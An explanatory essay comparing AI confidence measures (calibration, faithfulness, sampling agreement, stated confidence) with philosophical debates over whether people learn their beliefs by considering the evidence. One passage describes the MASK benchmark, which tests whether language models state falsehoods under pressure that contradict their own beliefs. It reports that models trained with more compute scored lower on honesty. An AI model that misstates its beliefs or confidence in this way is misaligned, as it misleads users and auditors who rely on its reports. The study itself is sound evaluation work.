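# Asking a Model or a Person What It Believes: Self-Report Compared with Answering the Underlying Question

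## Two ways to answer a question about your own belief

A self-report of belief answers a question about the speaker's own mind, such as "How confident are you that there will be a recession next year?" The question "Will there be a recession next year?" is only about the economy. Philosophers argue about how the two questions are related, because people often answer the first by thinking about the second. Psychologists face the same problem when they ask people to rate their confidence, as do researchers who ask language models how sure they are of an answer.

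Suppose an economist is asked how likely she thinks a recession is. For some weeks she has put the chance at about 30%, and she can say so without going back to the data. This is a direct self-report, because it describes a state she is already in. She could instead look at the latest employment figures, arrive at 40%, and report that as her belief. She would then be answering the underlying question about the economy and taking the answer as her own view. Philosophers call this the transparency method. Edward Mark, in *Looking Without to See Within* on the Blog of the APA, traces it to Gareth Evans's remark that someone who wonders whether he expects a third world war must look at the same facts as someone who wonders whether one will come.

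Either figure expresses a credence, a degree of belief from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If nothing has changed since the economist last considered the matter, both methods should give about the same credence. The results differ when the evidence has changed, when she reasons differently the second time, or when she had no earlier view. Her 40% may then be a better forecast than the other figure but a less accurate description of what she thought that morning.

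### Measuring whether a confidence is any good

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. Perfect calibration means that this holds at every level of confidence. Real data are finite, so researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare, within each bin, the average confidence with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its size:

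ECE = Σ (predictions in bin ÷ all predictions) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a forecaster judges 100 claims. She gives 0.9 to 50 of them, and 40 turn out true. She gives 0.6 to the other 50, and 30 turn out true. Her first bin is off by 0.1 and her second is exact, so her ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. The same predictions can get a somewhat different ECE depending on how one draws the bins. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions.

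A low ECE is easy to get. A second forecaster who knows only that 70% of the claims are true can give 0.7 to all 100 and score a perfect 0, but her numbers don't help anyone decide which claims to trust. Her forecasts lack discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure discrimination by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

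The Brier score takes both properties into account. It is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

Brier score = (1 ÷ n) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. The first forecaster's sum over the 100 claims is 40 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81 + 30 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.36 = 20.5, so the score is 20.5 / 100 = 0.205.

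| Forecaster | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 0.9 or 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.205 |
| Always gives 0.7 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 |

The second forecaster is better calibrated but does worse on the other two measures. This difference matters in practice. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that errs on 25% of questions and has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. The published AUROC values the paper reviews for factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

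All of these measures compare a confidence with the world. Faithfulness compares it with the speaker: it is the agreement between stated confidence and some measure of the speaker's own internal state, whether or not that state is accurate. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, give a formula for it, which for a single claim comes to

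Faithfulness = 1 − |expressed confidence − internal confidence|

They wrote the formula for verbal hedges. "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure" expresses the probability a reader would give to 1961 from the wording alone. The formula penalises a model equally for hedging an answer it holds firmly and for stating flatly an answer that could easily have been different. Some later work, such as *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), calls the match between expressed and intrinsic confidence "faithful calibration". The name is unfortunate because a report can have this property and still be badly calibrated in the ordinary sense.

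### Four ways to get a confidence from a language model

Checking whether a self-report is faithful requires a measure of the internal state, and a language model has several candidates, which follow from how it produces text. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. When a setting called temperature is 1, the software draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. When temperature is 0, it always takes the most probable token. A model has these probabilities whether or not it also has credences, which is disputed.

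The most direct method, token probability, calculates a model's confidence in an answer from the probabilities of its tokens. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) gives the usual version, which multiplies these probabilities. Two tokens at 0.9 and 0.8 yield 0.72. The product shrinks with length, so ten tokens at 0.9 each yield only 0.35. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) therefore uses the geometric mean, which brings the ten-token answer back to 0.9. Both versions still depend on how the answer is phrased, a deeper problem that Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) illustrate with the capital of France in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. A model can answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and the probability of each string partly reflects how likely the model is to use that phrasing. Multiple-choice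 questions avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter.

Sampling agreement gets around differences in phrasing by asking the same question many times and measuring the share of answers that say the same thing. Researchers differ in how they decide which answers count as the same. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, asked each question 100 times at temperature 1 and grouped answers by matching the text. Nakkiran and colleagues had a second model reduce every reply to a short standard answer before comparing them. In the 2024 paper by Yona and colleagues, a judge model checked whether each of 20 further answers contradicted the original one, so "August 4, 1961" supports "1961", though a strict text match would treat them as different. The method works without access to the model's probabilities but takes many runs per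 question.

P(True) comes from a new question. The researcher shows the model the original question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability of the token for "true". *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) makes "True" option A, requests the 20 most probable next tokens and looks up the probability of "A", while *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of several spellings of the word. The second paper also reports results for the 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. With one prompt, P(True) had a worse ECE than averaged token probability (0.252 against 0.166) but a better Brier score (0.253 against 0.268). Both Brier scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 that a constant answer of 0.5 would get.

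Kadavath and colleagues, who introduced the name P(True), described it as "a question about the world". The model judges whether an answer is correct by general standards, and in their set-up it could not tell its own text from text that somebody else had supplied. They contrasted this with P(IK), for "I know", a number they trained models to produce before any answer was proposed. P(IK) is about the model itself, because it estimates whether this particular model will get the question right. However, they noted that a model might learn how hard questions are in general without learning anything about itself.

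The fourth method is to ask the model how confident it is. Wei and colleagues asked for a best guess and a confidence "as a percentage". *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* shows the model its full answer and asks "How confident are you that the proposed answer is correct?", on a scale from 0 to 100. The reply is the model's stated confidence, which an ordinary chatbot user can get. According to Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, this method is popular largely because most deployed models do not expose token probabilities. That restriction rules out many other methods. Of the 27 confidence methods that *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares, 16 need access to the model's internals.

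Stated confidence is also the hardest of the four to interpret. A model produces "95%" token by token, like any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the figure is linked to the probabilities behind the answer. "How confident are you?" is worded as a request for a direct self-report, but a model can respond by assessing the proposed answer afresh, just as the economist can go back to her employment figures.

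### One answer and three numbers

Suppose a model gives the same answer to a factual question in 90 of 100 samples. On questions where its samples agree this often, it is right 60% of the time. When a user asks how sure it is, it answers "95%".

The calibrated report would have been 60%, and the faithful report would have been 90% if sampling agreement is the right measure of the model's state. The model gave neither figure, but its report was much closer to 90%. The table scores all three reports, with the Brier score calculated over the whole set of such questions.

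| Report | Faithfulness | Gap from accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.70 | 0 | 0.24 |

A change that improves the result in one column can therefore worsen the result in another. For example, getting this model to say 60% would make it better calibrated but less faithful by this measure.

It is far from certain that sampling agreement measures a model's internal confidence. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) applied three estimators of internal confidence to the same outputs from models that write out long chains of reasoning. For QwQ-32B on a set of very hard expert questions, average confidence was 0.82 using an estimator based on the model's hidden states (its internal activations), 0.70 using sampling agreement and 0.61 using token probability.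 The model answered 11% of the questions correctly. Scaling may explain part of the spread, since the token-based estimator is a log-probability that the researchers divided by eight and capped at 1. Even so, any claim that a report is faithful needs to specify which estimate of the internal state it is faithful to.

The 60% also depends on the set of questions, and an easier set would give a higher figure. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer. For the same reason, anyone who has the model's record can read "90 of 100" and write down the calibrated figure, 60%, without any help from the model. Guo and colleagues describe a simple procedure for this, histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed at that level in past data.

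The faithful number and the calibrated number can be the same. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that in base models, which have learned only to predict text, sampling agreement should often match accuracy. If a model were 70% confident by this measure but right only 60% of the time, it could predict text better by shifting some probability away from its most frequent answers. Training should already have made such an easy improvement, provided that the model can predict in advance how its answers will be distributed. Their experiments largely support this for short answers. They also find that the further training that turns a base model into an assistant tends to break the match, so the two numbers can differ in the chatbots people use.

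The right number depends on who is asking. A user who wants to know whether the answer is true, and will act on it, needs 60%. Knowing that the model would give the same answer nine times in ten is of little use to her unless she also knows how often such answers are wrong. Yona and colleagues (2026) nevertheless argue for giving users the faithful number. They say a model may be unable to tell when it is wrong but can in principle detect its own uncertainty, and a hedge that reflects this uncertainty lets it offer a doubtful answer as a hypothesis instead of withholding it. They illustrate this with a set of answers that have 60% internal confidence and are correct 60% of the time. The argument works there because the internal confidence is already calibrated. In the present example, a faithful "90%" would lead the user to trust answers that are wrong four times in ten.

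An auditor, by contrast, wants to know what the model actually believes, so that she can predict what it will do next or catch it misreporting. For her, 60% is the wrong number, because it would hide the fact that the model will almost certainly give the same answer again. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) build a test for this purpose in *The MASK Benchmark*. They first put a model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as a request for misleading publicity. Then they ask it about the same fact several times in neutral terms. If the answers are consistent, they count them as the model's belief and check whether the statement made under pressure contradicts it. A model that sincerely repeats a falsehood counts as honest but inaccurate. Across 27 models from early 2025 or earlier, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with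 honesty, so a model's score on one would have been a poor guide to its score on the other.

MASK uses neutral prompts to ask a model the underlying question about the world, and treats a stable answer as the model's belief. It covers only definite answers, not degrees of belief, so an auditor who needs to know whether "95%" was an honest report still has to choose a measure of the model's confidence to compare it with.

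## Arguments for and against finding out what you believe by considering the evidence

Gareth Evans's remark about a third world war comes from *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), where he also made the general claim that he can say whether he believes something by doing whatever he would do to find out whether it is true. Philosophers have mostly discussed this method for all-or-nothing beliefs, and degrees of belief raise further problems.

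Evans's claim that he must answer the question about his belief by considering the evidence is too strong. Gertler (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, points out that a person can answer from memory if she remembers telling a friend this morning that she feared a war was coming. Conlan, Merlo and Wright (2020), in *Eyes Directed Outwards*, add that a person can know, without considering any evidence, that she has never thought about the matter and has no view. Most philosophers therefore defend the weaker claim that considering the underlying question is one good way to find out what you believe.

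Even so, it is hard to see why the method should work. Troop movements and broken treaties are evidence about whether war will come, but they don't show what a particular person believes, since her expectations may be wrong. Richard Moran, who defends the method, asks what right he has to think that his reflection on the reasons for expecting rain has anything to do with what he believes about rain. In *The Puzzle of Transparency*, Neta treats this as the central problem for any account of the method.

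The problem is easiest to see when one writes the method out as an argument:

> There will be a third world war.
> Therefore, I believe that there will be a third world war.

Byrne (2011), in *Transparency, Belief, Intention*, concedes that inferring "I believe that p" from "p" is, by ordinary standards, about as bad as an inference can be, because the premise doesn't entail the conclusion or make it likely.

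### Three answers to the puzzle

Byrne nevertheless thinks that people reason this way all the time and gain knowledge by it. His rule is "If p, believe that you believe that p." Someone who applies it considers whether p is true and, if she concludes that it is, infers that she believes it. Byrne calls the rule self-verifying because nobody can reason from p as a premise without believing p, so her conclusion must be true.

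The guarantee holds even when p is false. Suppose a man believes a fortune-teller's false prediction that he will meet a beautiful stranger, though he has no good reason to. He applies the rule and concludes "I believe that I will meet a beautiful stranger", which is true. Strictly, Byrne counts a person as following the rule only if she recognises that p is true, so this man is only trying to follow it. But trying is enough to make his conclusion true, because it requires him to believe the premise. The similar rule "If p, believe that you know that p" has no such guarantee, since the same man would falsely conclude that he knows he will meet a beautiful stranger.

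Many philosophers hold that nobody gains knowledge by reasoning from a false premise, even when the conclusion is true. Byrne suggests that such reasoning usually fails because the conclusion could easily have been false. A conclusion reached by his rule could not easily have been false, so the usual objection doesn't apply. He also thinks the rule explains privileged access, which is the ability to learn about one's own states more reliably than an outsider could. The rule works only in one's own case, since concluding that a neighbour believes p because p is true will often lead to error. It requires only the abilities people already use to learn about the world, not a special faculty for looking into the mind.

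Critics reply that a method can guarantee true beliefs without providing a good reason for them. Neta imagines a logician who, through some quirk, proves a new theorem every time she accepts that she sees something green. She can know in advance that every belief she forms this way will be true, but she is not inferring the theorems from the colour. To infer, a person must take the premise to support the conclusion. Someone could sensibly take "There will be a war" to support "I believe there will be a war" only if she thought that no war could be coming without her believing it. *Embedded Mental Action in Self-Attribution of Belief* adds that ordinary inferences also work under a supposition. If we suppose that a war is coming, it follows that many people are in danger, but not that anyone believes a war is coming.

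Byrne could give up the word "inference" and say that people simply move from one belief to the other. Conlan and colleagues object that his view would then lose a main attraction, because some special mechanism would have to produce the second belief. They also doubt that anyone follows the rule as he wrote it. Either the star Proxima Centauri has more than two planets or it doesn't, so by the rule everyone should now hold one of two beliefs about what they believe. Yet nobody thinks they are at fault for holding neither. The obvious repair is to apply the rule only when one has concluded that p, but to do that a person must know what she has concluded, which is already knowledge of her own mind.

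Byrne says he is describing how people actually find out what they believe, and that we should assume this method gives them knowledge unless someone gives a compelling reason to think otherwise. His argument shows that the method is reliable about the conclusion a person has just reached, but it is less successful at explaining what entitles her to rely on the method.

Moran argues that people have this entitlement because they make up their own minds. An outsider who wants to know whether the economist expects a recession has to collect evidence about her, but she can settle the question by deciding what to think. When she deliberates, she assumes that her conclusion will determine what she believes. If she is entitled to that assumption, she is also entitled to answer a question about her belief by weighing reasons about the economy. Her authority is more like that of someone announcing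 a decision than that of a well-placed observer.

The idea that people find out what they believe by considering the evidence fits new questions better than ones they have already settled. Byrne notes that he knows he believes Obama was born in Hawaii simply by recalling that Obama was born there. His mind is already made up, so he doesn't deliberate. Neta accepts that people have the entitlement Moran describes but objects that Moran doesn't say where it comes from, or why it should be stronger for some people and topics than for others. *Embedded Mental Action in Self-Attribution of Belief* bases an objection on Moran's own concession that deliberation often fails to determine what a person believes. In those cases, a friend who has watched her for years may know better than she does what she believes.

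Boyle (2011), in *Transparent Self-Knowledge*, rejects the idea that the thinker moves from a fact about the world to a separate fact about her mind. He calls his own approach reflective and Byrne's inferential. According to *Embedded Mental Action in Self-Attribution of Belief*, he holds that believing something and knowing that one believes it are "two aspects of one cognitive state". On this view, a person who believes that a war is coming is already tacitly aware of believing it. When asked, she considers the war and puts into words an awareness she already had, without making a bad inference.

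Boyle's evidence for the tacit awareness is that people treat what they believe differently from what they merely suppose. Someone who believes war is coming might stock up on food, while someone who only supposes it for the sake of argument doesn't. He takes this to show that the believer already distinguishes, from the first-person point of view, between being committed to a claim and entertaining it. Byrne (2025), in *Comment on Matt Boyle's Transparency and Reflection*, compares his own view and Boyle's to looking through a window. On Byrne's view the glass is perfectly invisible, while on Boyle's the viewer is dimly aware of it while looking at the garden and can turn that awareness into explicit knowledge.

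Byrne objects with a parallel case about intention. A woman who has decided to go shopping will think about which bus to catch. A woman who expects someone to force her to go at gunpoint also believes that she will go shopping, but she reasons from that belief differently. This shows that a decision and a prediction affect a person's thinking differently, but not that either woman is aware of the difference. The same is true of belief and supposition. Boyle neatly avoids the bad inference, but he needs some independent reason to think that the awareness is there.

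### Gertler's objection that the method creates beliefs

All three accounts explain how a person can know a belief that she holds once she has considered the question. Gertler objects that this may not be the belief she was asked about. Suppose that at noon a friend asks, "Do you believe that it is raining?" and you have no opinion. You look out of the window, see rain, and reply, "Yes, I do." Your reply is true when you give it, but you had no such belief at noon and formed it because your friend asked.

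Gertler argues that a full account of privileged access must explain two things besides the reliability of the final report. A person who doesn't believe p when she starts to wonder about it should not end up saying she does. A person who does believe p then should normally end up saying so. The method violates the first condition in the rain case, because considering whether p is true can make her believe it.

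She compares considering the evidence to finding out whether your toes are wiggling by trying to wiggle them. If you succeed, you can correctly conclude that they are wiggling, but you won't have learned what they were doing before you tried. Neta makes the same point with a headache. If asking people whether they have a headache gave them one, they could all truthfully answer yes, and the questioner would learn nothing about how they felt beforehand.

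Byrne replies that he never claimed a person can discover what she believed earlier by examining the evidence later. His account covers only what she believes when she draws the conclusion. This protects his rule, but it doesn't answer the friend's question at noon. Neta thinks ordinary speakers who ask "Do you believe that p?" are asking about the present. They have other words for asking what someone would be willing to accept, so it would be odd if the question normally meant "Are you about to believe it?"

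Byrne later added a rule for people who have no view, which Conlan and colleagues discuss. Roughly, a person who is badly placed to know whether p is true should conclude that she doesn't believe it. For example, someone far from New Delhi who hasn't read an Indian newspaper today or spoken to anyone there can conclude that she has no belief about whether it is raining in the city. But the rule is not self-verifying, because she can follow it and still be wrong about whether she has a belief. She might have forgotten that she read the newspaper, or she might hold a belief without good evidence.

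The objection looks weakest for stored beliefs. Gertler learned long ago that Copenhagen is the capital of Denmark. If someone asks whether she believes it, she considers whether it is the capital, remembers that it is, and correctly reports the belief. Byrne can say that recalling a fact is another way of finding out whether p is true, so his rule covers this case as well as the rain example. Conlan and colleagues accept that this covers many stored beliefs, but not all. They describe a neurotic man with an obsessive conviction that a third world war is coming. He never investigated the matter, so he can't be remembering the result of an inquiry he has since forgotten. When he "considers whether there will be a war", he is consulting an opinion he already has.

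Gertler thinks that even in the Copenhagen case, the method works only if people rely on information they already had. Her example is a belief that most people have never put into words, that there are no bicycles on the moon. Asked whether there are any, they say no at once, since they know that nobody lives there and that astronauts would have no reason to bring one. It seems natural to say that they believed this all along, and the method can bring this out. But someone who looked the matter up first might report a belief that she had only been in a position to acquire.

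A person who wants to know what she believed before she was asked must exclude new evidence. Gertler argues that she is then no longer using Evans's method, because she would usually look outside to find out whether it is raining. She is like a diner whose companion asks whether she can see, in the mirror in front of her, who is sitting behind her. The diner is interested in the person behind her, but turning round would spoil the answer. Similarly, a person can think about the moon while drawing only on her memory. To do this, she must distinguish what she already knew from what she has just learned, and that distinction is about her mind.

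Defenders of the method therefore face a dilemma. The method may create the belief it reports if they allow new evidence, but it partly depends on looking inward if they exclude it. Better reasoning doesn't resolve the dilemma, since even an ideally rational person may have no opinion about the rain until she looks. Whether the restricted method, which excludes new evidence, still counts as "transparency" is partly a question about how to use the word. Gertler agrees that a person using it can keep her attention on bicycles and the moon and need not think about her evidence as evidence. The restricted method is also more useful for finding out what a person thought before the question came up.

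Even when people exclude new evidence, considering the question can still lead them to an answer that differs from what they already believe. Gertler describes a woman called Lucy who has long believed that she will marry her partner, Schroeder. Someone asks what she thinks the future holds for them. She happens to be worried about money, so his poor financial prospects come to mind, and she answers "I doubt we'll ever marry." Everything she considered was information she already had, and most of it supported her old belief. She gave too much weight to the part that was easiest to recall and put into words.

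Lucy's old belief may survive, in which case her answer misdescribes an attitude she still has. Or her reflection may change her mind for good, so that her answer was false when she was asked but is true from then on. The second possibility is worse for a questioner, because nothing Lucy says or does afterwards will reveal the mistake. Gertler based the example on experiments in which giving reasons changes people's attitudes. How much her objection matters in practice depends on how often this happens to beliefs, which she doesn't claim to know.

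### Beliefs that evidence does not change

The method can also miss a belief that a person already holds. Moran gives the example of a patient in psychoanalysis who concludes, from her analyst's interpretations and her own behaviour, that she believes a certain person betrayed her. When she considers whether that person did betray her, she finds no good reason to think so. If she used the method, she would report that she has no such belief. She knows about the belief only as her analyst does, by interpreting evidence about herself.

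Moran doesn't regard this as a refutation. He thinks that being aware of one's belief in the normal way means being aware of a commitment to its truth, which the patient lacks. He takes the method's failure as a sign that she is estranged from her own attitude. This is a reasonable defence of a claim about how a rational person ought to relate to her beliefs, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the patient believes.

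Gertler gives a more everyday case. Nick grew up believing that spilling salt brings bad luck unless one immediately throws a pinch over one's shoulder. As an adult he knows that the evidence is against it, but whenever he spills salt he feels a sense of doom and reaches for another pinch. If he considers whether spilled salt causes misfortune, he will say that it doesn't and that he doesn't believe it does. He does better if he vividly imagines salt falling from the shaker, notices his dread, and concludes that he still believes the superstition. He learns this by observing his own reaction, without considering whether the superstition is true.

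Gertler argues that Nick's attitude is a belief, not just a habit or a fear, because it combines with his desires as a belief would. When he wants to avoid bad luck, he avoids spilling salt, and when he is in a self-destructive mood, he spills some on purpose and skips the ritual. One could reply that Nick also believes spilling salt is harmless, and that the method correctly reveals this belief. Gertler agrees that he may hold both beliefs, but her objection requires only that he has one the method cannot find, and she takes his behaviour as good evidence that he does.

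Such cases raise a different problem for Boyle. If every belief includes awareness of itself, the patient must have known about her belief before the analysis began. Boyle accepts this and says that when a belief is not consciously accessible, neither is the knowledge of it. *Embedded Mental Action in Self-Attribution of Belief* questions this because people can be surprised to discover that they hold a belief. It is also unclear what the hidden knowledge would explain, since the patient cannot use it to say what she believes.

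### Cassam's argument that the knowledge is inferential

Many philosophers think that people know their own beliefs immediately, without evidence or inference, and Moran offers the method to explain how they can. Cassam (2011), in *Knowing What You Believe*, argues that the method cannot do this. He separates two meanings of "immediate". Knowledge is psychologically immediate if a person doesn't reach it by conscious reasoning. It is epistemically immediate if her justification for it doesn't depend, even in part, on her justification for believing something else.

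Someone who weighs the reasons for expecting a war is reasoning consciously, so the self-knowledge she reaches is not psychologically immediate. Cassam's argument about justification starts from Moran's own view that a thinker may treat a question about her mind as a question about the world only because she assumes that her conclusion determines her belief. Cassam calls this the linking assumption. Her justification for saying "I believe it" therefore depends partly on her justification for this assumption, which makes her knowledge inferential.

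A defender might answer that the linking assumption is merely a background condition of all deliberation, and that a person needn't have it in mind. But Cassam says it is then unclear why answering one question by considering the other should make sense to her. A theorist who knows about the link could explain why her answers tend to be right, but she could not.

He also argues that the assumption is sometimes false. He borrows an example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, in which someone considers the evidence and sincerely judges that foreign degrees are as good as those from her own country. Her hiring decisions and letters of recommendation show that she doesn't believe it. A judgment is a momentary mental act, while a belief is a lasting state that shapes what a person later thinks and does. Judging that something is true normally produces the belief, but prejudice can prevent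 it. So even a sincere judgment is only evidence of belief, and other evidence can outweigh it.

This gap also matters for Byrne, even though he calls the method inferential. His guarantee applies to what a person accepts at the moment she draws the conclusion. Conlan and colleagues observe that the judgment may not "stick", in which case she lacks the lasting belief she seems to be reporting.

Cassam doesn't conclude that the method is worthless. He thinks it's plausible that people usually know their beliefs without conscious reasoning, but that philosophers have confused this with the much less obvious idea that people know them without any evidence. Unlike an outsider, a person who uses the method still doesn't need to watch her behaviour to find out what she believes. But she has no special immunity from error, and it makes sense to check her report against what she does.

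### Armstrong's alternative: detecting beliefs from within

David Armstrong held in 1968 that the mind can scan its own states. Philosophers call this kind of view an inner-sense theory, because it treats self-knowledge as something like perception directed inward. Cassam describes a later version by Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, who imagine a person's beliefs as sentences in a box. When someone asks her whether she believes p, a monitoring mechanism searches the box. If it finds p, it copies the sentence and adds "I believe that" to the front. The person does no reasoning and needn't reconsider whether p is true.

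This is a theory of direct self-report, and it handles cases that the transparency method handles badly. The mechanism could detect a stored belief without creating a new one, and could detect nothing when a person has no view. If it were reliable, the resulting knowledge would be immediate in both of Cassam's senses. It might also detect a belief that conflicts with the evidence, such as Nick's. Inner-sense theorists needn't claim that it detects everything. Neta grants that it could miss many states and give people flattering ideas about their motives, yet still give them more reliable knowledge than they have of most other things.

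Neta also defends the theory against two well-known arguments that rational thinkers must know their own beliefs. Even if they must, the mechanism could make this possible. But he objects that the theory doesn't solve Evans's puzzle. It can explain how people know what they believe, but not why thinking about troop movements is a sensible way to answer a question about one's mind. Saying that some mechanism makes this work is like answering "How is free will possible?" by saying that some mechanism makes our actions free.

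Other objections concern the mechanism itself. Conlan and colleagues note that a scanner could make a plain mistake in a rational person whose mind is working properly. They cite Tyler Burge's arguments that such mistakes seem impossible in much of our self-knowledge. Cassam doubts that a belief is the kind of thing a mechanism could find in a box. Whether someone believes that foreign degrees are equal depends on how she would behave and respond to contrary evidence, and a stored sentence might not settle that.

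Armstrong's theory and the transparency method are compatible, since a person could have a scanner and still be able to consider the evidence. Byrne prefers to do without the scanner because the transparency method uses only abilities that people need anyway. That is a reason to look for a simpler explanation first, but it cannot show that people have no scanner. As Conlan and colleagues say, nobody can determine by reasoning alone how people actually come to know their own minds.

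### When the method and a direct self-report should agree

Some of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in the question "Do you believe that p?" García Rodríguez, in *Expression and the transparency of belief*, points out that it can be an invitation to decide whether to believe p or an inquiry into whether one already does. Shah and Velleman (2005) draw the same distinction in *Doxastic Deliberation*. They argue that deciding whether to believe p always comes down to asking whether p is true, because a belief is correct only if it is true. The transparency method is the right one for making that decision, and there is no reason to expect its result to match an earlier belief.

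If the question is about an existing belief, the economist's two answers should agree provided she already had a view, no new evidence changes it and she weighs the evidence as she did before. The cases of Moran's patient and Nick show that, for the answers to agree, her belief must also depend on her evidence. If she expects a recession because she is habitually gloomy, she may consider the evidence, find that it is against one and go on expecting it anyway.

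She cannot always tell whether these conditions hold, and it is especially hard to check by introspection whether a belief depends on evidence. Agreement between the two answers also doesn't prove that either is right. Nick might remember deciding years ago that the superstition was nonsense and say, without thinking about salt, that he no longer believes it. The transparency method would give him the same answer, even though he still throws salt over his shoulder at dinner.

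## Whether the method works for degrees of belief

Suppose the economist's credence that there will be a recession is 30%. The question "Will there be a recession?" has a yes-or-no answer, and she couldn't learn her credence from either one. If the transparency method also works for degrees of belief, some other question about the economy must have "30%" as its answer.

The obvious candidate is "How likely is a recession?" Tang points out in *Transparency and Partial Beliefs* that this question helps only if "likely" refers to something other than the economist's own confidence. If "30% likely" means "I am 30% confident", she has answered the question about herself in different words. Tang therefore goes through the usual kinds of objective probability, looking for people who know their own credence but would give a different answer, or none, when asked for the probability. He leaves out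 people like Moran's patient, whose access to their own beliefs is impaired. He doesn't require anyone to know an exact figure, since a person can know that she is roughly 50% confident.

### Relative frequency and objective chance

Relative frequency is the share of cases in which a given kind of event happens. It works well for a forecaster who has seen rain on 80 of 100 similar days. But Tang imagines Ida, who is 80% confident that the universe began with the Big Bang. The universe began only once, so Ida may think that asking about the frequency makes no sense, or that the frequency must be 1 or 0, and neither thought would lead her to 80%.

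Objective chance is the world's tendency to produce an outcome, regardless of what anyone knows about it. Because a one-off event can have a chance, this avoids the problem with the Big Bang, but it fails in a simpler case. Ida knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which. She is 50% confident that it will land heads, which seems rational. But she is certain that the chance of heads is either 1 or 0, not 0.5.

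In Tang's other example, Jack has no idea whether p is true until Sue, whom he knows to be right 60% of the time, tells him it is. He reasonably becomes 60% confident in p. But if someone asks him for the objective chance of p, he should say he doesn't know. Out of every 100 things Sue says, 60 might have a chance of 1 and the other 40 a chance of 0, in which case nothing she says has a chance of 0.6.

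*Knowledge of One's Own Credences* (Parent 2025) nevertheless bases an account of self-knowledge on statements of probability. Parent argues that when a person says "The probability of p is n" as if by reflex, it is a psychological law that she is expressing her own judgement. The argument then uses David Lewis's Principal Principle, which roughly requires a rational person who takes the chance of p to be n to have a credence of n in p. Noticing what she said can therefore give her a reason to be certain of her own credence. Byrne's rule for full belief guarantees a true conclusion even for an irrational person, while Parent's guarantee depends on the person's being rational. If the probability in question is chance, the account also doesn't help Ida or Jack, who have no single figure to state.

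### Evidential probability

The most promising candidate is evidential probability, which Tang calls epistemic probability: the degree to which a person's total relevant evidence supports a claim. Ida's evidence supports heads to degree 0.5 and may support the Big Bang to degree 0.8. Jack's evidence supports p to degree 0.6. The answers now match the credences in all three cases.

Tang thinks a defender of the method can answer the worry that people can't say what their evidence supports without first asking what they believe. If someone asks for your evidence that it will rain, you can say that the sky is dark without first considering whether you believe that it is dark.

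He thinks forgotten evidence is a harder problem. Suppose you were once 50% confident of something, and your confidence rose to 80% when a fairly reliable person told you it was true. Years later you have forgotten the conversation and learned nothing new, but you are still 70% confident. Nothing in your remaining evidence supports that 70%.

Forgetting the evidence is less of a problem for full beliefs, since a person can recall the fact, as Gertler does with Copenhagen. Das and Salow, in *Transparency and the KK Principle*, note that Byrne's version of the method starts from the claim and doesn't require a review of the evidence. But in Tang's case you can't start from the claim, because you don't accept it outright. You would have to start from "It is 70% likely", and it is hard to see how you could reach that judgement from the evidence you have left.

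A defender of the method could say that the memory itself is evidence, and that a clearer memory supports a higher credence. Tang agrees that the clarity of a memory may well show how confident you are. But using this clue means examining your own memory, and the method was supposed to let you look only at the world.

The other difficult cases involve people who are unsure what their evidence supports. Suppose Ida is fairly confident, but not certain, that a complicated mathematical statement is true. On the usual definition, any evidence supports a mathematical truth to degree 1 and a mathematical falsehood to degree 0. She therefore knows that the evidential probability is 1 or 0, but her credence is neither. An ideal reasoner would never be in this position, but the method is supposed to explain how ordinary people know their own minds.

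Tang gives a medical example to show that the problem isn't confined to mathematics. Callum, a trainee doctor, can't tell whether his evidence indicates that a patient's tumour is benign, so he is 50% confident that it is. Siti, a senior doctor he trusts, looks at the same evidence and tells him how likely the tumour is to be benign, but a loud noise keeps him from hearing whether she says "very likely" or "very unlikely". He is now quite sure that the evidential probability is either very high or very low, but he is still 50% confident that the tumour is benign, and he knows that he is.

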